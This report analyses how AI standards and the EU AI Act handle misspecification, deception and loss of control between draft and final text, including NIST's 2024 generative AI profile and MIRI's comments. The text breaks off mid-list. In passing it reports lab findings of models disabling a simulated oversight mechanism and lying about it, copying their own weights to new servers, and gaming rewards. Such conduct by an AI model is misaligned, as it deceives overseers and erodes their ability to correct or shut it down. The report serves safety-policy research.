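# How misspecification, deception and loss of control fare between draft and final text in AI standards

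## How AI standards are drafted, and the three risk concepts followed here

AI standards are documents that set out how organisations should build, test and manage AI systems. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes voluntary frameworks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly issue international standards. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, write European standards, some at the European Commission's request to support EU law. The EU legislature makes the law itself, which for AI is mainly the AI Act of 2024. All these bodies revise their drafts after outsiders comment on them, and the final text can differ a good deal from the first draft.

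Many of the risks in these texts are familiar from other technologies, such as faulty data, weak security and careless users. Some drafts also name risks that come from an AI system's own goals and behaviour, and three of these recur: misspecification, deception by the system, and loss of control. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI omits concepts that its draft named. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies build into many products), by contrast, requires its signatories always to assess four risks, including loss of control. Such histories are hard to compare because drafters may give the same idea different names or use a single term in several senses.

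### Misspecification and misalignment

Misspecification means giving an AI system an objective that does not capture what its designers want. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they choose a stand-in that a computer can score, and training pushes the system towards a high score. In one example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone rewarded for coverage hovers near users and collects the reward while its battery drains to a dangerous level. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the same problem in an experiment where feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

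Strictly, misspecification is a fault in the objective people give a system. When a system exploits that fault to earn reward in an effective but unintended way, researchers call the behaviour "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" mainly for training and studies "specification gaming" in models already in use. Because misspecification and these behaviours are so closely related, a drafter can delete one term and keep most of the idea under another. NIST's request for public comment on the security of AI agents covered harm from "specification gaming or misaligned objectives", according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

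Misalignment is the wider concept. It covers any case in which a system's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or users intend, whatever the cause. Misspecification is one cause. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Collecting the coin was a good objective, so a standard that only told developers to specify objectives carefully would address misspecification but not this failure.

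In its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with smarter-than-human AI, offered NIST a broader definition of misalignment that includes conflict with human "values, intentions, or expectations". Under that definition, a system could be misaligned while doing exactly what its developer wanted, if that conflicted with other people's values. The narrower meaning, tied to developers and users, excludes such cases.

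### Three meanings of "deception"

An AI system deceives when it causes false beliefs in its users, developers or evaluators in a way that serves its objective. An ordinary factual error is not deception, because the false belief it causes serves no objective. Bengio and colleagues define deception by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. In one laboratory test they describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done.

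The word "deception" also appears in texts about people who deceive others with AI. When a fraudster makes a deepfake (a fabricated recording of someone saying or doing something they never did), the tool is working as its user wishes, so Bengio and colleagues put scams and fraud under malicious use. Labels on synthetic media may help against this kind of fraud, but they would do nothing about a model that misleads the engineers testing it.

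In manipulative design, a company builds a product to change what people believe or do without their full awareness. Bengio and colleagues report concern that companion chatbots, for example, may encourage addictive behaviour or create emotional dependence. If the company intended that effect, the system is working as designed, and the fault lies with the company.

The three can be hard to tell apart in practice. MIRI cites sycophancy, in which a language model tells users what it expects they want to hear. Suppose a chatbot learned to flatter because its training rewarded user approval. If its developer wanted honest answers, the flattery is deception by the system, caused by misspecification. If the developer wanted users to stay longer and did not much mind how, it is manipulative design. When classifying a passage, it helps to ask whose goal the false belief serves. A final text that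 keeps "deceptive" only in a rule about deepfakes has dropped the concept of deception by an AI system, even though a word search would suggest otherwise.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the chance. The researchers still controlled those servers. If an agent did the same on machines its operators could not reach, the copy would keep running after they switched off the original.

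Sources disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. A chatbot that behaves erratically until its developer repairs it would not meet the first definition but might meet the second. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption would make people lose control even if no AI gained it.

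Loss of control also has active and passive forms. In the active form, a system gets around or opposes human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over decisions, out of trust or competitive pressure, until they can no longer follow or overrule them. Standards have long had rules for human operators, and a clause on human oversight can address the passive form without addressing the active one. Such a clause is therefore weak evidence that drafters kept the active form.

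Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but one can occur without the other. As Uuk and colleagues point out, a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, while safeguards might still contain a misaligned one. A person could also deliberately direct a system to undermine control. Of the three concepts, misspecification is a cause, deception is a behaviour, and loss of control is an outcome. A drafter can therefore cut misspecification and keep loss of control, and some texts come close to doing this. Drafters may also cover what a model can do (capability) but leave out what it tends to do (propensity). Bengio and colleagues treat both as necessary for loss of control, together with a deployment that gives the system the opportunity.

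### From draft to final text

NIST has the simplest procedure, since its staff write the text and make the decisions, and nobody outside the agency votes. For its main AI framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST issued a request for information, held workshops, published a concept paper and then released drafts for comment. It describes the process as consensus-driven and says it considered all suggestions.

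Comment letters on drafts are usually public. NIST posted its draft profile for generative AI on 29 April 2024 and later published about eighty submissions, from OpenAI, Microsoft and the American Bankers Association as well as from safety groups such as MIRI and Apollo Research. The published list gives each submission's author and date but not NIST's response. A newer pilot adds a stage in which NIST develops "zero drafts" with public input and passes them to standards bodies as proposals. NIST expects that those bodies will probably change the drafts again.

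ISO and IEC leave decisions on standards to national standards bodies. According to ISO, a new project needs the support of a simple majority of the relevant committee's participating members, at least five of which must nominate experts. A working group then writes successive working drafts, and its experts act in their own right rather than as national delegates. The participating members comment on the next version, the committee draft. All full members may then vote on the enquiry draft, formally the Draft International Standard, over about three months. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The final draft goes to a yes-or-no vote of about two months, with the same thresholds. However, according to Standards Norway (2024), an approved enquiry draft goes straight to publication unless the committee's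 leaders decide that a final draft is needed.

Outside organisations can take part through liaison arrangements. Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), committee-level liaison organisations cannot vote, but committees should treat their comments the same way as those of national bodies. National bodies open the enquiry draft to comment in their own countries. The compiled comments and the committee's answers normally stay inside the committee system, so an outsider who buys the final standard may have no way of learning why a sentence in the draft is missing from it.

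CEN and CENELEC follow a similar path with the Commission at both ends. The Commission starts it with a formal request that identifies the legal requirements the standards should cover. A joint committee called JTC 21, which the two organisations set up in June 2021, drafts the AI standards. Commission representatives attend its meetings as observers and do not write the text, the European Commission explains. When the committee reaches consensus, the draft goes to public enquiry for 12 weeks, during which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the final text then faces a formal vote of eight weeks. In CEN it needs at least 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all those voting. CENELEC asks for a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes. The committee may skip the formal vote if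 the enquiry vote was positive and it accepted no technical changes. (An accelerated procedure adopted in 2025 altered this path for some of the AI standards.)

After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise.

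The European comment record is the most frustrating of all because it is thorough but restricted. The committee must decide on every comment from the enquiry, and CEN instructs its secretary to prepare a "table of decisions" and circulate it with the revised draft. A researcher would want that table, but under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not go outside the bodies cooperating in the work.

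The EU legislative process is more open, but only partly. The Commission publishes a proposal with an explanatory memorandum. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position. Negotiators from the three institutions then agree on a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote to adopt it. The public can read the proposal, the responses to the Commission's consultations, both positions and the amendments that members of Parliament tabled. The negotiators' working tables are much harder to get, and some have reached the public only through leaks or requests for access. The code of practice was drafted in a separate process led by independent experts.

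### Where in a text a concept stands

A sentence can keep its wording between draft and final text and still lose its force, because some parts of a standard cannot contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011) reserves "shall" for requirements that allow no deviation. The editing firm EditFast's *Standards Development Organizations Editing and Proofreading Services* quotes the ISO/IEC rule that notes "shall not contain requirements". Definitions may not contain them either, according to the copy of the drafting rules that Metanorma hosts. Standards Norway's training course *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024) explains that a normative annex is part of the requirements, while an informative annex is there to help the reader. A standard could therefore define loss of control carefully in its list of terms without requiring anyone to address it.

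EU laws have a similar divide. The numbered articles are binding. The recitals before them give reasons, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Footnotes, too, normally explain or qualify the text without imposing duties of their own.

How much the position matters depends on the document. A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who claim to follow it. The stakes are higher in a harmonised standard, because a company that follows it gains the presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers, even if the drafters removed a risk along the way. NIST's frameworks are entirely voluntary, so position there mostly affects how prominent a risk is. MIRI's complaint about the 2024 draft concerned prominence. The draft put "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" in a category about how people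 and AI systems interact, and MIRI wanted misalignment to have its own category.

### Five outcomes for a concept

This report uses five words to describe what can happen to a concept between two versions. The examples in the table all start from the same invented draft clause: "The provider shall test whether the system deceives its evaluators."

| Outcome | Meaning | What the next version might contain |
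|---|---|---|
| Kept | Same idea, same scope, same place | The clause, perhaps with lighter grammar |
| Renamed | Same idea under another term | A duty to test for "systematically misleading outputs to evaluators" |
| Moved | Same idea in another part of the text | The same point in an informative annex |
| Narrowed | The idea covers fewer cases | A duty to test only whether the system hides that it is an AI |
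| Dropped | No passage expresses the idea | Nothing on deception by the system |

A concept can have more than one outcome. For example, drafters often soften an idea when they move it into an annex. They can also promote a concept from an example in a list to a named category of risk. The hardest choice is between "renamed" and "dropped". A general duty to make systems "robust" might cover deception on a generous reading, but a developer could satisfy it without thinking about deception, so "dropped" is the fairer description.

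### Evidence for why a text changed

A change between draft and final text is the weakest evidence of why the change was made. If "misalignment" is in the draft but not in the final text, we know that the term was removed but not who wanted it removed. The drafters may have bowed to pressure, or they may equally have shortened the document, merged two categories or decided that the term was confusing.

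A match between the new wording and somebody's comment is somewhat better evidence that the comment caused the change, especially where the wording is unusual and the comment came first. Still, with about eighty letters on a single draft, one of them is likely to match almost any change, and several commenters may have asked for the same thing. Commenters do claim credit for changes. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, told NIST it was glad to see some of its earlier feedback in the second draft of the AI framework. ITI could see that the text matched what it wanted, but it couldn't know whether NIST would have written the same words anyway.

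A reason stated by the drafters counts for more, because they know what they did and have publicly explained it. It may still be incomplete, or be the most presentable of several reasons. One possible reason is that a concept is not ready for a standard. NIST used a version of this argument when it chose topics for its zero drafts, looking for material that was "mature enough for standardization". Drafters could say in good faith that loss of control is not ready. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged the evidence only "weakly plausible", meaning that support was real but limited, not that the probability was low. They also warned that such risks may look less mature than risks with simpler causes even when the danger is comparable. Drafters can therefore give this reason sincerely while relying on a standard of proof that favours risks with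 simpler causes.

Testimony from a participant is the strongest of the four. A participant can describe the objection that got a clause removed, or the concession that kept it in, and neither may appear in any published document. But participants forget things, and many favored a particular outcome. An account is most credible when a second participant or a dated document supports it, and even then it may explain only one meeting in a process that took years.

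How far up this scale an outsider can get depends heavily on the body. With the letters NIST publishes, an outsider can easily find matches but will struggle to find reasons. CEN and CENELEC record a decision on every comment, but only people inside the process can read those decisions. For the AI Act, the published positions often show which institution wanted a phrase, but seldom what it got in return for dropping it.

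## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 to 2023

The AI Risk Management Framework offers guidance to any organisation that builds or uses AI. Congress called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST published a concept paper in December 2021, drafts in March and August 2022, and version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. None of the four texts mentions deception by an AI system. Misspecification and loss of control appear in some of the texts but not others.

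| Concept | Concept paper | First draft | Second draft | Version 1.0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of AI systems | Named as a need | Absent | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Emergent properties | Absent | Absent | In the overview and appendices | In the appendices only | Moved |
| Human control | User "override" | Appeal and override | Adds a warning about weak oversight | Adds processes for oversight | Kept and expanded |
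| Shutdown | Decommissioning only | For "misbehaving systems" | For systems that "deviate" from what people intend or expect | Adds human intervention | Renamed, then expanded |
| Catastrophic risk | Named as a challenge | Absent | A reason to stop | A reason to stop | Dropped, then restored in another role |

### Alignment and misspecified objectives

In the overview of its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), NIST cited effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as an example of what makes AI risk unusually hard to manage. It added that people dealing with possible catastrophes should consider "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". NIST did not define alignment or specify any activities for it.

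The first draft, published three months later, omitted the whole passage. It includes the question of whether a system's outputs are "aligned with societal values", but this concerns society's values, not whether a system does what its developers intend. In version 1.0, the verb "align" applies to the decisions people make about AI. NIST had earlier used severe effects as an example of how AI differs from other technologies. From the second draft on, it wrote that AI's effects, like those of other technologies, can be long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, and high- or low-impact.

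NIST gave no reason for the deletion. The closest to an explanation is in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, by four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports that NIST was open to covering catastrophic risks but saw a need to turn high-level principles into guidance that organisations could act on. That would explain why NIST removed an undefined word that was not tied to any activity, but the remark is general and does not mention the deletion.

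NIST never named misspecification, but two phrases came close to describing it. In the first draft, NIST wrote that AI systems sometimes "do not operate as intended" because they infer from patterns in data without understanding what causes those patterns. This resembles the case of the agent that learned to go to a place when its trainers wanted it to collect a coin. NIST dropped the sentence from the second draft and referred instead to the limitations of "proxy development", which may mean choosing a measurable stand-in for what people want.

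Avanade, a technology consultancy, commented on NIST's second draft that it was "not obvious" how proxy development was a limitation. NIST changed the phrase to "limitations in AI and ML processes" in version 1.0. The change fits the comment, and the simplest explanation is that NIST was clarifying an unclear phrase. If so, the framework lost its closest reference to misspecification without anyone objecting to the idea.

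One late edit, by contrast, left more room for goals that a system picks up in training. The second draft defines an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", while NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has only "objectives", which no longer implies that people define whatever a system pursues. Nothing else in version 1.0 builds on this change.

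Version 1.0 also asks organisations to determine whether a system achieves its "intended purposes and stated objectives". The drone that hovers near users until its battery runs down would meet its stated objective but not its intended purpose, so a careful reader could use this clause to catch misspecification. However, an organisation could also satisfy the clause without asking whether the objective was a good one.

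### Emergent properties

In the second draft, NIST introduced the term "emergent properties", meaning abilities or behaviours that appear in a system although nobody designed them. It warned in the overview that AI systems "may exhibit emergent properties", and in the same paragraph it named "the AI system itself" as one possible source of risk. NIST also listed ways AI differs from ordinary software, including the difficulty of predicting how emergent properties might fail in large pre-trained models.

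Avanade objected that the middle of this paragraph "misses the mark". It called a sentence about unknown mathematical representations convoluted and suggested giving examples of common flaws instead. In version 1.0, NIST replaced the paragraph with examples, such as training data that changes over time. This removed the sentence Avanade had criticised from the overview, along with those on emergent properties and on the system itself. The appendices still mention emergent properties, and NIST added an item there on the inability to predict or detect AI's side effects "beyond statistical measures". The concept is therefore less prominent in version 1.0, but there is no sign that NIST rejected it.

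### Human control and shutdown

Shutdown has the steadiest history of the five. NIST's first draft listed the ability to "quickly shut down or modify misbehaving systems" among practical approaches to safety. The second draft dropped "quickly" and replaced "misbehaving systems" with systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". The new phrase is drier but close to a definition of misaligned behaviour. Version 1.0 added human intervention as a third option.

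A matching item in the Core, the part of the framework that lists what organisations should do, calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. The item appears in all three later texts, and in version 1.0 NIST added that somebody must have clear responsibility for using these mechanisms.

The changes on oversight are mixed. The second draft warns that the experts who are supposed to oversee a system are "not necessarily able" to do so if they had no role in developing it. NIST cut that sentence from version 1.0 but added an item in which it asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. That item addresses passive loss of control, but no version addresses the active form. In all the deactivation clauses, NIST assumes that the system will let people switch it off, and it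 does not ask anyone to test that assumption.

### The passage on ceasing development

NIST developed the framework's strongest sentence on catastrophic risk in stages. In the concept paper, it wrote that early information about a system should inform decisions, including those "to stop development or to refrain from deployment". In the first draft, it wrote that unacceptable risks raise the question of "whether an AI system should be designed, developed, or deployed at all". Both texts present stopping as an option for the organisation to consider.

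NIST's second draft recommended that where a system presents the highest risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can sufficiently mitigate the risks. This applied when negative impacts were imminent, severe harms were already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". The recommendation brought back the word "catastrophic", which was absent from the first draft.

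The recommendation survived into version 1.0 with several small edits:

- "The highest risk" became "unacceptable negative risk levels".
- The three situations became examples, introduced by "such as", so others may also count.
- Imminent negative impacts now have to be "significant".
- The halt lasts until the risks can be "sufficiently managed", where the draft had "mitigated".

The last edit loosens the condition for restarting work. Elsewhere in version 1.0, NIST lists mitigation as one possible response to a risk, along with transferring, avoiding and accepting it. On a literal reading, an organisation could therefore resume work after "managing" a catastrophic risk by accepting it, although that would be hard to reconcile with having called the risk unacceptable.

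NIST also moved the passage from a section on risk tolerance to one on risk prioritisation. Avanade had commented on the same page of the draft that prioritisation "comes from risk measurement, not risk tolerance", which may well have prompted the move. In that comment, Avanade did not question the recommendation to stop.

It is harder to say who asked for the recommendation. In its introduction to the second draft, NIST credits only "constructive feedback received". Avanade's notes on the first draft contain no such request. Barrett and colleagues come closer, advising organisations to consider declaring some uses of a system unacceptable. They first published their paper in June 2022, two months before the second draft, but this advice is in an edition they revised in February 2023, after version 1.0 had appeared. It is also about ruling out uses, whereas NIST's sentence is about halting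 work on a system. NIST's own earlier wording about stopping development is at least as plausible a source.

The recommendation is also weakly placed. It appears in the introductory part of the framework, and no item in the Core mentions catastrophic risk. The closest item is a determination of whether "development or deployment should proceed". A company that worked only through the Core's tables could make that determination without considering catastrophic risk.

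### Requests from researchers and companies

Barrett and colleagues drafted detailed guidance on catastrophic risk partly because they assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write it. In their view, NIST had so far treated such risks "more in terms of challenges" than as a subject for such guidance.

They wanted organisations to look for unintended uses and misuses of their systems, and to include catastrophic-risk factors when assessing possible impacts. To assess impacts, they adapted a rating scale from NIST's guidance on security risk, adding factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. They also proposed a separate profile (a version of the framework tailored to a particular use or technology) for general-purpose AI.

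Version 1.0 meets some of these requests in general terms. NIST added "potentially beneficial uses" to the things organisations should document, and a line about anticipating risks from use "beyond intended use". It also introduced cross-sectoral profiles, with large language models as an example, and published a generative AI profile in 2024. But Version 1.0 has no rating scale for catastrophic impacts. The additions on use could have come from elsewhere, since the draft EU AI Act already referred to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as Barrett and colleagues themselves point out.

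The researchers use "objectives specification" to mean the alignment of a system's behaviour with its designers' goals. They recommended immediate inclusion only for guidance that was clear, checkable, quick to draft and unlikely to impose unreasonable costs, and they listed methods for measuring objectives specification among the ideas for versions after 1.0. The absence of objectives specification from version 1.0 is therefore poor evidence that NIST overruled the researchers, since they too seem to have thought the guidance was not ready.

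Industry's requests overlapped with those of Barrett and colleagues. The US Chamber of Commerce's Technology Engagement Center asked NIST to address "situations where risk cannot be measured" and to suggest reasonable steps "without limiting innovation". Barrett and colleagues quote this request to support their own position that organisations should manage risks they cannot yet quantify.

Both parts of the Chamber's request have counterparts in the final text. Version 1.0 asks organisations to document risks that they will not or cannot measure, whereas the second draft covered only risks they would not measure. NIST also added that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. This matters for loss of control because a company could otherwise treat the lack of a metric as reassurance. NIST added "pro-innovation" to its list of the framework's aims in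 the second draft, so its description of those aims in version 1.0 as having "remained intact" since work began is not quite accurate.

Companies also asked for different things. Amazon Web Services proposed wording changes to the second draft, with a comment explaining each. Avanade, a consultancy, wanted NIST to explain that an organisation can sometimes "take on more risk in pursuit of some business goal". But it also warned, in its notes on the first draft, that adding AI to a company's ordinary risk register would probably limit the assessment to harm to the company, "ignoring impacts on people and society". NIST kept its advice to integrate AI risk into wider company risk management. On this point, Avanade asked for more attention to society than the final text gives.

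### How the framework's design favours some concepts

NIST decided early to organise its framework around characteristics of trustworthy AI. According to its *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), the agency proposed eight of them in its request for information, before it wrote the concept paper. Version 1.0 has seven, including "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient". A risk fits this scheme easily if it is the lack of one of these characteristics. For example, bias is a lack of fairness, and a data leak is a lack of privacy.

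Misspecification fits less well because it is a cause, and its effects may show up under several headings. If a badly specified system fails its tests, an organisation will record a problem with validity and may never examine the objective. Deception fits even less well, since it undermines the tests meant to establish all the other qualities. NIST warns in version 1.0 that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use, but does not mention that a system might behave differently because it is being tested.

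The framework also has to suit every sector. In an appendix to version 1.0, NIST notes that some systems, such as models that improve video compression, may not need human oversight. Guidance on a system that resists shutdown would be irrelevant to most users of such systems, which is a fair reason to leave the details to a profile. Because the framework is voluntary, NIST also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. This is in tension with the passage on ceasing development, because the developer decides whether to accept the risk of a catastrophe that would harm society.

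Still, the framework's design did not force NIST to leave these concepts out. The appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software lists problems that need not match any of the seven characteristics. It includes emergent properties, and could just as well have included systems that pursue the wrong objective.

### The 2025 call for a revision

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These are not among the concepts tracked in this report. In version 1.0, the change would most clearly affect a category on workforce diversity, and it might also affect the subcategory on environmental impact. A revision limited to those subjects would not change the passage on ceasing development or the wording on shutdown.

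NIST's online resource centre presents version 1.0. NIST has scheduled a review of the framework, with formal input from the AI community, by 2028. Researchers could then propose the guidance on objectives that they withheld in 2022.

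## NIST's generative AI profile, 2024

NIST covers particular technologies in profiles of its main framework, and in 2024 it wrote one for generative AI, the models that produce text, images, audio and video. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for the profile by 26 July 2024. NIST accepted comments on its April draft until 2 June and approved the final text on 25 July, so its staff had less than eight weeks to review them.

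NIST shortened the document considerably between the draft and the final text. According to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, the draft listed 12 risks and more than 400 actions that developers could take against them. The final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), lists 12 risks and about 210 actions. Some wording probably disappeared just because NIST was cutting. That explanation is weaker for the wording about goals, because it was part of a risk's description and NIST kept all 12 risks.

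| Concept | April draft | July text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goals | Part of "Human-AI Configuration" | Not among the risks | Dropped |
| Deception by the system | Part of "Human-AI Configuration" | False content that may deceive users | Narrowed |
| Loss of control | Not among the risks | Not among the risks, though some actions concern halting and deactivation | Never named |

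### Goals and deception in "Human-AI Configuration"

"Human-AI Configuration" is NIST's name for what can go wrong when people work with AI systems. In its letter, MIRI quotes the April draft as including "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" in this category. The draft apparently included deception by the system too. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group in Oxford, complained that the category mixed aspects as different as "automation aversion and deceptive model capabilities".

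In the July text, the category covers only effects on people, who may treat a system as if it were human, distrust it even where it works well (algorithmic aversion), defer to it too readily (automation bias), rely on it too much, or become emotionally entangled with it. NIST does not mention goals or deceptive capabilities in the definition or in the longer description that follows.

NIST's new definition centres on "the human", who anthropomorphises the system and experiences everything else the definition lists. A badly specified objective does not fit because it is a fault in the system rather than something that happens to its user. NIST may therefore simply have wanted a tidier category. An organisation can put one team in charge of how its staff use chatbots, but finding out what a model has learned to pursue requires different people and tools.

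### MIRI's letter

MIRI had asked for two categories: Human-AI Configuration, which would keep over-reliance, emotional entanglement and the other human-side risks, and a new one, Misalignment. The new category would cover mis-specified goals, deception, manipulation, power-seeking, long-term planning and the release of agentic systems (systems that pursue goals and act with some independence) without proper safeguards. MIRI argued that misalignment needs its own measurements and precautions, and that it can arise without any human interaction. A warning label that might keep a user from trusting a chatbot too much would not stop a model from copying itself to another server.

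The July version had no Misalignment category, and its Human-AI Configuration category contained exactly the risks MIRI had wanted to leave there. That match alone is weak evidence that NIST followed MIRI's letter. The draft already included the human-side risks, so removing goals and deception for any reason would have left much the same list.

The suggested actions are far better evidence. MIRI proposed about two dozen additions and amendments, and five of them have close counterparts in the final text.

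| Subject | MIRI's proposal | NIST's final action |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a new domain | Set up warning systems, for instance for when a system gains new information or capabilities | Nearly the same sentence, without the example |
| Guardrails | Review them regularly, along with the reasons for first judging the system safe | Nearly word for word the same |
| Circumvention | Evaluate the system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures" | Evaluate its "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures" |
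| Existing protections | Verify that security and safety measures still work | The same, for security measures only |
| Deactivation | Ensure that people can deactivate systems "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary" | The same, without the words on incentives |

MIRI wrote the sentence on new domains as an amendment to one of NIST's existing actions, so it began with "Additionally". The final action has the same sentence in the same position, including the "Additionally". Somebody at NIST must have worked through MIRI's letter line by line, so the agency is very unlikely to have overlooked the main recommendation on the letter's first page.

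MIRI was worried about a system that gets around its own safety measures, for example by disabling its monitoring. NIST's edited version of MIRI's wording most naturally describes a system that somebody else tricks, as when a user words a request to slip past a filter. NIST also linked the action to weapons information and information security. A company could test its chatbot against a list of such tricks and reasonably say that it had done what NIST suggested, without checking what the model does on its own.

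NIST kept the deactivation proposal but cut MIRI's explanation of why it might fail, which was that a company may have strong economic or social reasons to keep a system running even when safety requires switching it off. Keeping the system running for those reasons is passive loss of control.

NIST did not adopt MIRI's proposals to evaluate whether a system can evade or manipulate evaluations, or to run tests as if the system were working against its safety measures. It also left out regular tests of whether operators understand what a system is doing, and a requirement to make an affirmative case for safety before continuing with a system that could cause large-scale harm. The proposals NIST adopted would suit almost any software product, while most of those it left out matter only for a system that might act against its operators or could do great damage.

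### Requests from other commenters

Like MIRI, Murray and colleagues found fault with Human-AI Configuration. They used it as their example of a risk too multifaceted to manage, because its parts need "wholly different" mitigation. They recommended defining the risks more granularly and proposed six new ones: labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference.

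None of the six became a category. The July text keeps April's twelve risks, some under new names, so NIST does not appear to have been open to new categories from anybody. Its refusal of MIRI's category therefore looks less like a judgement on misalignment in particular. Some of GovAI's subjects appear elsewhere. NIST mentions labour markets and "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and may all fail in the same way, as examples of risks that go beyond a single system. It also includes a line on democratic processes, but nothing comparable on loss of control.

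NIST received two separate letters objecting that one category mixed unlike things. Because the list was closed to new entries, the easiest fix was to delete whatever did not belong. If NIST removed goals and deception for this reason, safety researchers who wanted more attention to both helped get them removed. The documents fit this account, but no drafter has confirmed it.

The letters from outside the safety field give little evidence that industry lobbying removed the wording. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, made seven recommendations on the draft, and none concerns a system's goals. It objected to the burden of more than 315 actions that NIST had marked as "foundational", a label absent from the final text. It singled out an action on sharing data for reproducibility, which is also absent from the final text. It also asked NIST to tie each risk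 to the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST added a line doing so under every risk.

This last request might have contributed indirectly to NIST's deletion of goals. SIIA's table puts Human-AI Configuration under explainability and fairness, and a badly specified objective is hard to describe as a failure of either. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, similarly recommended treating generative AI risks as extensions of general AI risks. But NIST linked the category to six characteristics, including safety and validity, where goals would have fitted well enough, so the scheme did not force NIST to delete them.

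Garcia (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, dealt mainly with copyright and with methods for tracing the origin of content. He mentioned deception, but meant people who use AI to deceive others. In a smaller request, he asked NIST to replace "plagiarized" with "copyright infringing" to "reduce intentionality and anthropomorphization of model outputs". NIST kept "plagiarized" but added a footnote reporting that some commenters found the terms "hallucination" and "fabrication" too human for a model's errors.

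NIST lists inappropriate anthropomorphising as a risk, so its staff may have been reluctant to write that a model has goals or deceives people. The concern is reasonable, and they could have addressed it by defining deception in terms of outputs and their effects.

### What remains of the three concepts

Deception now appears mainly under "Confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a model presents with confidence. Such content may leave users "misled or deceived". NIST gives the examples of a model that supports a wrong answer with invented logic or citations, and one that falsely claims to be human. It explains confabulation as a natural result of how these models work, since they produce text that resembles their training data. On this account, a model misleads people without pursuing any objective.

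NIST goes further in one sentence, listing as "emerging areas of study" the extent to which language models can deceive people, the mechanisms involved, and the possible risks from adversarial prompting of such behaviour. In the last of these, a person is again the source of the deception. The profile does not cover models that mislead the people testing them.

The reference list includes two works on deception in the full sense: a 2024 survey by Park and colleagues, and a 2023 report by Scheurer and colleagues, whose title states that language models "can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure". NIST links to neither in the body of the profile. It may have deleted a passage that cited them, or it may have taken them from Murray and colleagues, who cite both.

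Loss of control has left an indirect trace in a footnote, where NIST suggests that organisations could sort the 12 risks into malfunctions, misuse and systemic risks. NIST derived this scheme partly from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which lists loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside faulty products and bias. Murray and colleagues cite the report on loss of control. The report came out in May 2024, after NIST's draft, so NIST must have added the footnote during the revision.

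NIST adopted the heading "risk from malfunction" and put five of its own risks under it, including confabulation and harmful bias, but not loss of control. NIST was sorting its existing list, which had no entry for loss of control, though its staff clearly had a recent international report that named the risk. They put Human-AI Configuration under misuse by humans, a category that fits emotional entanglement poorly and a system's goals even worse.

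Among the suggested actions and in the appendix, a few fragments are left:

- Organisations should document a model's "optimization objectives". NIST does not suggest asking whether those objectives capture what the designers want.
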